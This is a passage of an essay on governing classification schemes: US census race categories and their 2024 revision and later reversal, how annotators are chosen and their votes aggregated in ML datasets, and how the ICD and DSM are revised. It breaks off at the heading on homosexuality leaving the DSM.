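Most people counted under "Some other race" were Hispanic. The census form asked first whether a person was Hispanic and then for the person's race, with no Hispanic box in the second question. In 2020, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic, more than 23 million people, either gave no race or were classified as "Some other race" alone, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024).

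A custodian can easily track a residual category such as "Some other race". Its growth is a clear sign that the list doesn't fit, but doesn't show what would fit better, so the Bureau had to test alternatives. In an experiment alongside the 2010 census, it gave some households separate questions on race and Hispanic origin, and others a single combined question with "Hispanic" as one of the boxes. Up to 7% of people marked "Some other race" under the separate questions, compared with less than 0.5% under the combined one. The share marking "White" was also lower under the combined question, at roughly the level reported in older tables as "non-Hispanic white".

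The Bureau repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in 2015, sending different versions of the form to 1.2 million addresses, of which 51.9% replied (Jones and Bentley, 2017, *Overview of 2015 National Content Test Analysis Report on Race & Ethnicity*). Interviewers then followed up on about 75,000 cases to find out how people understood the questions and preferred to identify, and the Bureau used those answers to check accuracy.

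On the paper form, 27% of Hispanic respondents skipped the separate race question. Only about 2% skipped it online, where the form prompted them once to answer, so the paper format was part of the problem. But even with the prompt, the race question had no Hispanic box. On the combined question, which had one, about 70% of Hispanic respondents marked only "Hispanic". The follow-up interviews showed that Hispanic people answered more consistently when the combined question included detailed checkboxes.

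### Testing a new category

Starting in the 1990s, organisations of Arab Americans and others asked for their own category, because the directive counted people from the Middle East and North Africa as white. The budget office refused in 1997, since nobody agreed on whom the category should include. Its membership would differ depending on whether it was defined by language, religion or geography.

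To avoid this problem, the Bureau collected 15 published definitions of the region from universities, research centres, non-governmental organisations and federal agencies, and included every country that appeared in more than half of them. This gave 19 nationalities, from Algerian to Yemeni. The Bureau added 11 wider or cross-border groups, such as Kurdish and Berber. It also surveyed extra people from 12 groups that some might want to include, such as Armenians, Turks and Somalis.

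About 85% of people from the region reported their origin under "White" when the form lacked the new category, and nearly 80% used the new category when it was offered. Among Iranians, the figures were about 80% and 85%.

The budget office also used the test to decide whom to leave out of the new category. Some commenters wanted it to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese, but when given the choice, only 12.6% of Armenians, 8.0% of Sudanese and none of the Somalis in the test marked it. The figure for Somalis is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test form printed "Somali" as an example under "Black", and "Lebanese" and "Egyptian" as examples under the new category. Respondents may partly have been following these examples. A better test would have left out the examples for the disputed groups or randomly varied where they appeared.

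Choosing the checkboxes within the category also required a rule, and the rule changed. The 2023 proposal spread six boxes across the region, with two for Arab nationalities from the Middle East, two for North African nationalities and two for groups that were not Arab. The final version uses the region's six largest groups in the United States. This replaced the Moroccan box with an Iraqi one, leaving Egypt as the only North African country with a box.

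### The worry about Afro-Latinos

Some commenters feared that the combined question would make Afro-Latinos, people who are both Black and Latino, harder to count. On the old form, people who answered "yes" to the Hispanic question still had to answer a separate question about race. On the new form, a single tick is a complete answer, so a Black Dominican might mark only "Hispanic or Latino" and not be counted as Black.

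The evidence conflicts. In the 2015 test, the number of Afro-Latinos did not differ significantly between the two formats, though it was slightly higher on the combined form with checkboxes. But the drafters of the 2024 revision also had researchers individually interview Afro-Latinos who had marked both "Black" and "Hispanic" when they signed up. About half of them marked only "Hispanic" on the combined question.

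Both findings can be right. The field test compared totals, which could match even if each form missed many Afro-Latinos. The interviews were too few to give a national rate, but they showed how the same people answered different forms, which a comparison of totals can't show. The budget office adopted the combined question and made Afro-Latinos a priority for further research. That was defensible given the totals, but it meant that the people with the most to lose might wait ten years, until the next regular review, for a remedy.

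### Who decided in 2024

Most of this evidence existed by 2017. The first Trump administration stalled the revision that would have used it, and the Biden administration restarted the revision in June 2022. Career staff from the budget office and the Census Bureau led a working group from 35 agencies. The group published its proposals in January 2023, allowed three months for comment, and received more than 20,000 comments. It also offered the public 94 half-hour listening sessions, and about 3,350 people joined its online meetings.

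The working group could only make recommendations to the budget office, which made the decision. Richard Revesz, the presidential appointee who headed the office's regulatory branch, signed the new standard in March 2024. It has seven categories of equal standing: the five races from the 1997 standard; "Hispanic or Latino", which had been a separate ethnicity; and "Middle Eastern or North African", which is new. People may mark as many as they like.

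The office overruled its drafters on a few points and explained why each time. The working group had wanted agencies to choose their own detailed subgroups, but the office insisted on a common list so that figures from different agencies could be compared. It also removed a sentence from the instructions, "Note, you may report more than one group." In the 2015 test, instructions with that sentence had done as well as the old ones or slightly better. In another test, run after the working group had finished, far fewer people marked several groups when the instructions included the sentence. Designers of labelling instructions should expect such conflicting results and test the complete wording once editing is finished.

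The Census Bureau uses a code list to decide where write-in answers such as "Guyanese" belong among the seven categories. This list gets much less attention than the categories themselves. In 2024 the Bureau invited comments on it. Coritz and Marks explained in *Census Bureau Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates* that the Bureau would change a code only if research supported the change and the result fitted the directive's definitions.

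The way census answers are coded can change which race category many people are counted in. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the number of Americans counted as two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, and that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to better question design, coding and processing. In a training dataset, the annotation manual or the labelling model's prompt plays the same role. If a board approves the list of classes but an engineer can rewrite the prompt without its approval, the engineer holds much of the board's power.

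### Delay, then a proposal to stop asking

Despite all this care, a new administration could delay most of the revision by pushing back dates. Agencies had asked for more time, so the budget office gave them five years to comply, until March 2029. Even the four years that the working group suggested would have run past the next presidential election.

*Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, an NPR story published by Michigan Public, reports that in 2025 the budget office put off compliance with the new race categories until 28 September 2029 without giving a reason. The office also postponed the agencies' published plans twice. In April 2026 the Census Bureau still intended to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, but on 11 May it announced that it would keep the 1997 categories. Some agencies have already changed their forms, so the federal government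 now uses two schemes.

Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee that helped write the new standard, saw no possible reason for the reversal except the administration's policy. Denice Ross, chief data scientist under Biden, told the same reporter that the method behind the 2024 revision would "survive any review". Conservatives had long been suspicious of the revision. Project 2025, a policy programme from the Heritage Foundation, called for a review because the new data might favour progressive causes. Whether or not either side's conduct amounts to political capture, the procedure had an obvious gap, because the budget office could suspend the change just by setting a new date, even though adopting it had taken 21 months and a public consultation.

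The administration went further in September, when the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed a rule that would ban questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the 2030 census and exclude noncitizens without a green card from the count that divides seats in Congress among the states. The Bureau argues that a count for that purpose should be "colorblind" and free of questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race".

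The Bureau also gave practical reasons. Schneider (2026) reports in *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered* that it believes dropping the questions would protect privacy and raise response rates. The privacy argument is weaker because the administration banned the Bureau's newest privacy protections that summer. The claim about response rates is plausible, since a shorter form is less work, but the 2015 test can't confirm it because every version the Bureau compared asked about race in some way.

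Directive 15 would not prevent the removal of the race question, because it governs how agencies collect racial data but doesn't require any of them to collect it. Adding one box within the question took nearly thirty years of lobbying and two large field tests, yet the rules for the categories set no requirements for removing the question altogether. Other laws require the Bureau to take public comments and to send Congress the census topics by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later.

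The Bureau first allowed 33 days for comment, then extended the deadline to 2 November. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the rule, counted 149,928 submissions, and on 10 November the Bureau was still publishing the last of them. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) lists some of the senders: 153 House Democrats against the rule, 45 House Republicans for it, 26 state attorneys general, the American Statistical Association, and many tribes. In an outside analysis of the first 52,424 published comments, 86% opposed the proposal. People who comment aren't representative of the public, and campaigns on both sides recruit them. An agency has to answer serious objections regardless of how many people make them.

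### Whether to have the category at all

People who want a colour-blind state think that a government should not sort its citizens by race even for a good purpose, because doing so keeps alive the divisions it is meant to heal. They also point out that anyone in power can use an official list. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by Russell Vought, who now runs the budget office, argued in May 2026 that racial targets and racially drawn voting districts depend on an authoritative federal scheme. A better example than any of theirs is from 1942, when the Census Bureau gave the army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped it round them up.

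Civil rights groups counter that people can discriminate without official categories. A landlord can turn away a Black applicant after hearing a name or a voice, whatever categories the census uses. Without data by race, the applicant will find it much harder to show a pattern. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation, told the Bureau that it depends on reliable census data to investigate complaints and win voting-rights cases. The Supreme Court has recently weakened the Voting Rights Act, so the data may become less useful in those cases, but it would still have uses in housing, schools and health.

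The American Community Survey would still ask about race, but Terri Ann Lowenthal, a census consultant, says in Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* that its figures are too coarse for enforcing civil rights law. The survey reaches only a sample of households, and statisticians use the census to correct it and other surveys.

Both sides are partly right. Abolishing the official list would make racial targets harder to set, since they depend on it. It would mostly make private discrimination harder to prove, since people can discriminate without a list. Which effect matters more depends on how common each practice is, and measuring that requires racial data. That is a reason to be slower to drop a category than to add one, but it doesn't settle the matter for someone who objects to official racial sorting on principle.

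But the proposal is not consistently colour-blind. Contreras reports that the Bureau could still take people's race from existing government records, and has not said whether those records would replace people's own answers. If they did, the state would still classify everyone by race, and people would lose the say over their own label that they gained in the 1960s.

France's census has long had no race category. It asks about nationality and place of birth, and in 2007 the Constitutional Council ruled against using race or ethnic origin as a basis for studies of diversity. Researchers instead ask where people's parents were born, or send employers matched job applications under different names. These experiments have repeatedly found discrimination against applicants with North African names. So a country can detect discrimination without a racial census, but it will know much less about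 where discrimination is worst, and the grandchildren of immigrants are hard to identify in the data.

Brazil's military government left the question about colour out of the 1970 census. The question returned in 1980 after scholars and Black activists campaigned for it, but the missing 1970 data could not be collected afterwards.

### The same categories in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have borrowed the US census race categories, often without the rules that came with them. In 2019, Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo released FairFace, a set of 108,501 face photographs meant to correct the shortage of non-white faces in earlier collections. They started from the census categories, divided "Asian" into smaller groups, treated "Latino" and "Middle Eastern" as separate races, and dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found too few pictures of them. Workers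 on Amazon Mechanical Turk then judged each person's race by looking at the photograph, much as census takers judged race by sight in 1890.

Some commenters on the 2024 revision pointed out that an observer's label records how others see a person, rather than how that person identifies. Such labels can be useful to someone testing whether a camera works less well on dark faces. They become a problem when a user of the data treats a stranger's guess as the person's identity.

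Researchers also use census figures to guess the race of people they can't ask. American lenders generally may not record a borrower's race except for mortgages, so regulators have estimated it from surname and address. Let $s$ be the surname, $g$ the neighbourhood and $r$ a racial group. If surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, then

$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

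Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. Suppose also that a neighbourhood holds one in 100,000 of the country's white people and four in 100,000 of its Black people. The probability that a borrower with that name and address is Black is then $0.4 \times 4 / (0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 4)$, or about 73%. The census has supplied both the surname and the neighbourhood data for such estimates. Without a race question in 2030, anyone who audits a lending model this way would have to use older or less detailed data.

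Dialect is the most relevant case for a training corpus. In 2016 Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor used census figures for the neighbourhoods people tweeted from to identify tweets in African American English. Three years later Maarten Sap and colleagues used that work to test programs for detecting abuse, and found that some were up to twice as likely to flag these tweets as offensive as they were to flag others. Developers use similar programs as toxicity filters. None of the filters had a rule that mentioned race, and nobody could have found the fault without some way of sorting the tweets by dialect.

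### What a dataset designer can copy

A census differs from a training dataset mainly in that it asks people about themselves, while a dataset usually labels them, or what they have written, without asking. Under Directive 15, agencies should preferably use a person's own answer. If they can't get one, they may ask someone who knows the person, match existing records, or rely on an observer, and they must disclose which method they used in statistical surveys. Nearly every label in a web corpus comes from an observer, generally a program. Recording who or what attached each label takes little work, and it would stop users from mistaking a guess for a person's own answer.

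When the contributors are known, the designer can ask them about the categories. The speakers whom India's language programme records can say what language they are speaking and whether "Konkani" is the right name for it. For web text, a designer could write to the owners of a few hundred pages that a filter has rejected. It could ask the farm workers' union, for example, whether its page about insults is toxic.

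A web page also can't skip a question or write in a better answer, as a census respondent can. The Census Bureau learned that its list was failing from the growth of "Some other race", but curators using a scheme without a residual category, such as WebOrganizer, get no such warning. A dataset should have an "other" class with room for a note, and its custodian should publish the size of the class with every release. The threshold for concern is a matter of judgment, but if a tenth of the items are in that class, somebody should read a few hundred of them and look for a missing category.

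Testing is easier with documents than with people. The Census Bureau had to give different forms to different households, because people who have answered one version may answer the next one differently. Labeling a document doesn't change it, so a team can label the same 2,000 items under the old and new schemes and list every item that changes class, in days rather than years. The team can't reproduce the follow-up interview, because for a class such as "controversial" nobody's answer settles whether an item belongs.

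Public comment takes more work for a corpus than for a census, because people know that the census will count them but hardly anyone knows that a public corpus contains their writing. An open call will mostly attract companies and organised campaigns. The custodian should therefore publish sample items with their proposed labels, consult the groups the labels describe, and pay people for their time if necessary. A ninety-day comment period, as in 2023, seems reasonable for a new scheme but far too long for adjusting a spam rule.

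The American record supports having a separate body approve what the drafters write. The budget office improved the draft in 1997, when it gave Native Hawaiians their own category, and again in 2024, when it removed the sentence that had backfired. Engineers know where a scheme breaks down but have no mandate to decide what counts as hostile to strikers. A ministry has a mandate but sometimes also has an interest in the answer. Legislators are poorly placed to write the classes themselves, as the "octoroon" category in the 1890 census suggests. Specialists could reasonably draft and test the categories, and a publicly accountable board could approve them, giving written reasons whenever it departs from the draft. The board should also give written reasons for postponing or suspending a scheme, since the American procedure failed at that point. This arrangement does not settle how to keep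 the board independent.

The power to have no category must be used more carefully in a dataset than in a census, because removing a category can change what gets filtered or only what can be checked. If the designers of a toxicity filter drop its category for race and origin, the filter stops removing documents for that reason. If the custodian of a corpus drops its dialect labels, the filters work the same way, but nobody can check whether they remove one dialect more than another. A model trained on the corpus can still pick up the dialect from the words.

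Directive 15 allows agencies to use its categories to measure what happens to people, but not to decide who is eligible for a federal programme. A custodian could likewise allow labels for dialect, religion or ethnic group in audits and forbid them in any filter or sampling rule. The army's use of the census in 1942 shows the danger of such labels, since a corpus with every author's religion marked could help a hostile government target people by religion. An audit needs only a sample, so the custodian can label a few thousand documents, keep those labels apart from the released data, and destroy them after the audit.

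## Choosing and instructing the people who apply the labels

A board can approve a definition of "toxic" without knowing which pages will get the label. One annotator might mark the farm workers' page toxic because it quotes insults, while another might pass it because the union condemns them. The meaning of "toxic" in the finished dataset then depends on which annotators the team chose, what it told them about quotation, and how it settled their disagreements.

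In 2022 Paul Röttger and colleagues described two ways to set up a labeling task. In prescriptive annotation, everyone applies the same written rule, so a disagreement means somebody made a mistake or the rule is unclear. In descriptive annotation, people report their own judgment, and disagreement is part of the result. Either can work, but problems arise when a team asks people what they find offensive and then treats the less common answers as errors.

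### Instructions for outsourced workers

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) concluded that clients largely determined how annotators interpreted the data, and that most people involved took the clients' categories for granted. They had spent several weeks at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and conducted 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer-vision practitioners. Their study questioned earlier research that traced biased labels mainly to annotators' personal views.

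A later, larger study, *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022), analysed 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews from three online platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. In one task, workers had to label the race of people in photographs as "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" or "Ambiguous". They could choose only one label, and could use "Ambiguous" only if they could not identify the person's race.

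Many of the Latin American workers said this kind of classification made no sense to them, because an American company had based it on American ideas about race. The people in the photographs also had no say in how they were classified, whereas Americans have chosen their own race on the census since the 1960s. The rule about "Ambiguous" also hid the problem from the client, because it discouraged workers from using the only class whose frequent use would have revealed it.

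Other tasks contained similar assumptions. "Foreign language" meant any language except English. In a task that sorted faces into male and female, "Other" was only for pictures with no face. A worker named Gonzalo said that the clients for a hate-speech task would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and would mark his work wrong if he labeled it that way.

Workers had little reason to object. Some instructions warned that people would be banned and not paid for "low quality" answers, and platform workers could not send feedback to the clients. At the Argentine company, most workers said they would follow the client's opinion when unsure. When pay depends on matching the client's answer, agreement between annotators may only show that they are good at guessing what the client wants. Miceli and Posada found many of their interviewees through online groups and personal contacts, so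 the study can't show how common these conditions are.

Annotators are also the first to find gaps in a scheme. One client's instructions for labelling street scenes covered sitting pedestrians, and a later update added a label for people lying on benches or on the ground. A public body could pay annotators for time spent reporting such cases, answer each report in writing, and publish the answers with the scheme. Otherwise the decisions about these cases, which are as much a part of the scheme as its definitions, will be scattered through emails.

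### Whether an annotator's background changes the label

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Jews, Muslims and women. Each post got six ratings for toxicity, three from members of the group it was about and three from other people. The two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

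Outsiders labelled posts about a group toxic more often than the group's own members did, especially posts about women, Jews, and LGBTQ people. But for posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that Asian annotators saw. Adding members of a group to a panel could therefore make a toxicity filter remove either more or less text about that group.

Identity probably doesn't explain the whole 27.5%. With only three ratings on each side, two panels drawn from the same group would also disagree about some posts. The posts were machine-written, and most came with an invented conversation around them, so the rate could differ for real posts.

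Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected many more ratings per item, about 32 for each of 1,000 AI-generated images. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and deliberately favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.503 between the youngest and oldest raters.

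These differences are small, so a person's group is a weak predictor of how that person will vote. The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers asked how harmful other people would find the image, the figures for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), the gap between the two kinds of score was smaller for women than for men, and larger for White annotators than for others. A designer who wants people's own reactions should ask for them directly.

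Small average differences can still change the labels of particular items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five and looked for images that a panel from one ethnic group would probably call unsafe and a panel of everyone else would call safe. Among the 450 images in the "bias" category, they found 24 to 28 such images (about 6%) for each of the South Asian, Latino and Black panels. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, cites an earlier experiment in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about toxicity.

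Quotas based on a single trait can miss groups whose members judge alike. In the image study, young Black raters agreed with one another much more than with outsiders, but young raters as a whole agreed with one another barely more than with outsiders. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) avoids the problem by grouping annotators by how they labelled earlier items. This needs no data on anyone's race or religion, but the resulting groups have no names, so a farm workers' union couldn't find out whether people like its members had been consulted.

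Recruitment also depends on which devices people own. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, and that most annotation tasks are unusable on one. A public body that recruits through an ordinary online platform would miss these people even if it set its quotas carefully. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 groups and paid them $22.50 each, or roughly $16,000 in total before platform fees.

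### How a majority vote loses a minority's view

Most projects have several people label each item and keep the most common answer. Suppose 20% of people find an item harmful and 80% do not. A panel of five drawn at random records "harmful" only if at least three members say so:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{5-k} = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 \approx 0.058$$

If a fifth of people object to each of 1,000 items, and five randomly chosen people label each item by majority vote, the dataset would record about 58 of the items as harmful. A larger panel makes this worse, because the chance that an item is recorded as harmful falls from 10.4% with three people to 5.8% with five and 1.2% with eleven.

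When the majority vote decides the label, adding annotators helps if the question has a right answer. If a fifth of annotators misread a street sign, a larger panel will outvote them more reliably. But when the question is whether something offends people, those in the minority haven't made a mistake, and a larger panel more reliably excludes their view from the final label.

A dataset can keep every annotator's vote instead of reducing the votes to a single answer. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) calls the single answer an aggregated label and the individual answers disaggregated labels. A soft label gives the proportion of annotators who chose each answer. With only five annotators, this is a rough estimate. If 20% of people would choose an answer, the soft label for one item could easily be 0% or 40%, but the average over many similar items will be close to 20%.

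To see what a model learns from each kind of label, let $q$ be the average share of "harmful" in the labels for such items and $p$ the probability that the model predicts. Training minimises

$$-\left[\,q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. A well-trained model would therefore predict about 20% from the full spread of votes, but 5.8% from the majority labels. According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), switching to the full spread takes one changed line in existing software. Projects kept using majority votes mainly because annotation platforms expected a single answer.

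Keeping the full spread of votes protects people only if the filter's cut-off is low enough. A filter that drops items scoring above 50% would keep this item under either method. At a cut-off of 15%, only a filter using the model trained on the full spread would drop it. How much objection is enough to drop an item now depends on a published number, which somebody has to defend, instead of on how the votes are counted.

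### What quotas change

Quotas matter when objections are concentrated in one group. Suppose seasonal workers are 20% of the population. Of these, 80% find the item harmful, compared with 5% of everyone else, which again makes 20% overall. The result for a panel of five depends on who gets the seats and how the votes are counted:

| Panel of five | Rule | Chance of recording "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
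| Drawn at random | Majority | 5.8% |
| One seasonal worker, four others | Majority | 1.1% |
| Three seasonal workers, two others | Majority | 55% |
| Five seasonal workers | Majority | 94% |
| Drawn at random | One vote is enough | 67% |

Guaranteeing seasonal workers one seat, in proportion to their numbers, makes the label less likely than a random draw does. Random panels sometimes include several seasonal workers, and the quota rules that out. A proportional quota combined with a majority vote can therefore look fair while leaving the minority worse off.

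Reserving three seats fixes this item but lets one group decide nearly everything. It is better to recruit enough people from each group and publish their results separately. Readers would then see that about 80% of seasonal workers and 5% of everyone else object, and could argue about what the filter should do.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes a more ambitious method. The method fits a set of readable rules to each group's judgments, then adds the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. This keeps objections that a vote would discard. But the rules can only make an item count as more unsafe, so a group that finds an item harmless can't stop it from being marked unsafe. Outsiders in Suvarna and colleagues' study often saw harm that group members did not, so a filter built this way could remove text that the group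 itself wants to keep.

### A test on hate speech

Keeping individual votes helps less in practice than the arithmetic implies. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Votes were split on nearly half of the training posts. Of 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

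Those disputes seem to come from where the crowdworkers drew the line between labels, not from carelessness. The crowdworkers had highlighted the words that justified their choice, and in 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the highlighted words were the same.

The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small and now old language model. The first was trained on majority labels, the second on soft labels, and the third had a separate output for each frequent annotator. All three classified at least 80% of undisputed posts correctly, but only 55% to 58% of disputed ones. Soft labels made no significant difference, and the version with separate outputs did worst on the disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be addressed before training, for example by replacing the two classes with a scale of harm from 1 to 5.

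Their results support that claim less strongly than they suggest. The test seems to have counted the majority's label as correct, so a model that had learned the minority's view would have scored lower. On the hate-or-offensive disputes it got wrong, the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 71%, compared with 65% for the model trained on soft labels and 50% for the one with separate outputs. This difference is useful to a custodian who sends doubtful pages to human reviewers, because an overconfident model flags too few pages.

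### What states require

China has unusually detailed rules for annotators. Under the Standardization Administration of China's annotation standard, in force since November 2025, annotators must complete training and pass an examination on the law, the labelling rules, the software, data security and how to recognise risky content. They must requalify periodically and after any major change to the rules. The organisation running the work must divide it among people who label, review, arbitrate and supervise.

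Under the final wording, nobody may both label and review in the same task, but a reviewer could also arbitrate, and so rule on a dispute that their own review had started. The 2024 draft, which CSET translated, barred people from holding more than one role in a task. The drafters also cut the recommended share of safety annotations from 30% to 3%, although the draft figure applied only to fine-tuning data. The safety rules should cover all 31 risk categories in the main standard.

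When annotators disagree, the arbitrator makes and records the final decision. In the example of the item that 20% of people find harmful, about 67% of random panels of five would be split, so one person, trained and examined on the official rules, would decide about two thirds of such items. This should make the labels consistent, but it would also remove most of the public's disagreement from them.

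When someone corrects a faulty label, the standard requires the organisation to record the original label, the new one, who chose each, and when. An inspector could use these records to find the classes where corrections are most common, which probably have the weakest definitions. The standard does not require annotators from different regions or ethnic groups, and it sets no minimum pay.

The EU's AI Act regulates the process more loosely. Developers of high-risk systems must manage how they annotate data, check it for bias and describe their labelling procedures, but the act lets them decide whom to hire and who reviews the work. Even a duty to describe the procedure would improve on common research practice. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier check of machine-learning papers that used Twitter data. Of the papers that had people label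 data for the study, about 75% gave some information about who the annotators were, 55% gave their number, and none reported what crowdworkers earned.

Munir and colleagues found that people increasingly check labels suggested by a model instead of choosing their own, and tend to accept any suggestion that looks plausible. Neither set of rules fully addresses this problem. China's standard allows software to check labels as long as people then verify a sample. A stronger safeguard would be to have reviewers label part of the sample before they see the software's answer.

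A model is also a doubtful substitute for a varied panel. Rastogi and colleagues told a small Gemma model to rate images as a member of each demographic group would. Its ratings had a correlation of only about 0.23 with the group's real ratings, up from 0.02 without the instruction. Today's larger models may do better, but a custodian should check them against real people before relying on them.

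### Experts or a representative panel

The best argument for experts is that a vote can't settle some questions, such as whether a drug dose is dangerous or a leaflet meets the legal definition of incitement. Experts who know a rule well should also apply it consistently, which matters to publishers. If two unions post the same advice, a filter should not keep one page and drop the other because different panels read them. Experts can also explain their labels, so a union whose page was dropped could challenge their reasons, which it couldn't do if it were given only a vote count.

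Experts can also spare other people unpleasant work. Muhumuza and colleagues want members of targeted groups to label abuse aimed at those groups, but they acknowledge that reading it repeatedly harms the annotators. They ask for fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support. A public body that can't provide these should use fewer annotators from targeted groups and give them only the disputed items.

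The case against using experts is that they may share blind spots. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, raters trained in safety policy had passed many images in the "bias" category that the varied panel found harmful. But the researchers did not know the trained raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from the effect of who the raters were. They also used the higher of each varied rater's two harm scores, which would increase the number of images the panel flagged. A clearer example is the evidence, cited in Munir and colleagues' review, that academic and clinical experts overestimate how well people with intellectual disabilities understand simplified texts.

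High agreement doesn't show that an expert panel is right, because a manager can raise agreement by dismissing whoever dissents. Software that weights annotators' labels can have the same effect. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that some projects give more weight to annotators they estimate to be reliable. If the estimate depends on agreement with colleagues, someone who consistently holds a minority view will look careless, and their labels will count for less. To tell dissenters from careless annotators, a team can give each annotator some of the same items again a few weeks later. Dissenters will mostly repeat their earlier answers, while careless annotators will often change them.

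Expert and representative panels are best at answering different questions, so a designer should separate the questions before choosing the panel. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark for several countries and languages, has annotators judge whether an answer enables harm or illegal acts under local law and social norms, and separately whether it is culturally appropriate. Its panels are too small to show how opinion varies within a country (in India, four people for each of three language groups), but its way of separating the questions would suit a public dataset.

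For the farm workers' page, trained reviewers could decide whether the union is insulting anyone or only reporting insults. Seasonal workers and other readers could say whether the page would hurt or offend them. If the reviewers find that the union is only reporting insults and the readers are divided, the custodian should keep the page and record the votes.

Discussion can help with the hardest items. Munir and colleagues cite a study of hate speech in conflict zones in which annotators disagreed on as much as 71% of items, and local experts had to talk through the context to resolve them. But junior members may defer to senior ones, so each person should vote privately before the discussion, and the dataset should keep those votes alongside the agreed label.

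## Revising the categories, and what disease classification teaches

If annotators keep disagreeing about the same kind of page, the scheme probably needs changing, and its custodian has to do that without making the older labels useless. Custodians of disease classifications have long experience of this. The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), now in its eleventh revision, which countries use to count causes of death and illness. The American Psychiatric Association keeps the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), which American clinicians use for diagnosis and which matters to insurers and courts. The current DSM is a 2022 update of the fifth edition.

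### From proposal to transition

| Step | ICD | DSM |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Anyone can submit one on a WHO website | Clinicians and researchers write to a standing committee |
| Expert group | WHO advisory groups for each field of medicine | Panels for each group of disorders, under a task force |
| Field trial | Clinicians in several countries try out the draft | Clinicians in hospitals and ordinary practice try out the draft |
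| Vote | Member governments, at the World Health Assembly | The association's trustees, after its assembly of members' representatives |
| Adoption | Each country picks its own date | Clinicians, insurers and courts switch to the new edition |
| Transition | Statistical offices code the same deaths under both revisions | Insurers and researchers convert older diagnoses |

Adoption can take years. The World Health Assembly approved ICD-10 in 1990, but the United States first used it for deaths in 1999.

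The expert groups have a lot of power, and the psychiatrists have guarded theirs. In 2012 a coalition of psychologists asked for an independent review of the most disputed proposals for DSM-5. John Oldham, president of the American Psychiatric Association, replied that no outside organisation could match the association's range of expertise (quoted in Dx Revision Watch, *American Psychiatric Association rejects call for independent review of DSM-5 proposals*, 2012).

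In the main DSM-5 field trial, at 11 academic centres, two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately and the researchers compared their diagnoses. The DSM-5 Task Force (2011) also described a second trial in routine practice, with psychiatrists and about 500 clinicians from each mental health specialty. The usual measure of agreement is kappa. If $p_o$ is the share of patients on whom the clinicians agree and $p_e$ is the share on whom they would agree by chance, then

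$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If two clinicians each diagnose depression in 20% of patients, they would agree on 68% of patients by chance alone, so agreeing on 77% gives a kappa of only 0.28. The DSM-5 trial reported that value for major depression and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. A trial of ICD-11 reported values from 0.45 to 0.88, but both clinicians attended the same interview, which made agreement easier.

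A field trial tests whether people apply a category the same way. Even if psychiatrists in the 1960s had agreed almost perfectly on which of their patients were homosexual, their agreement would not have been evidence about whether homosexuality was an illness.

### Homosexuality leaves the DSM

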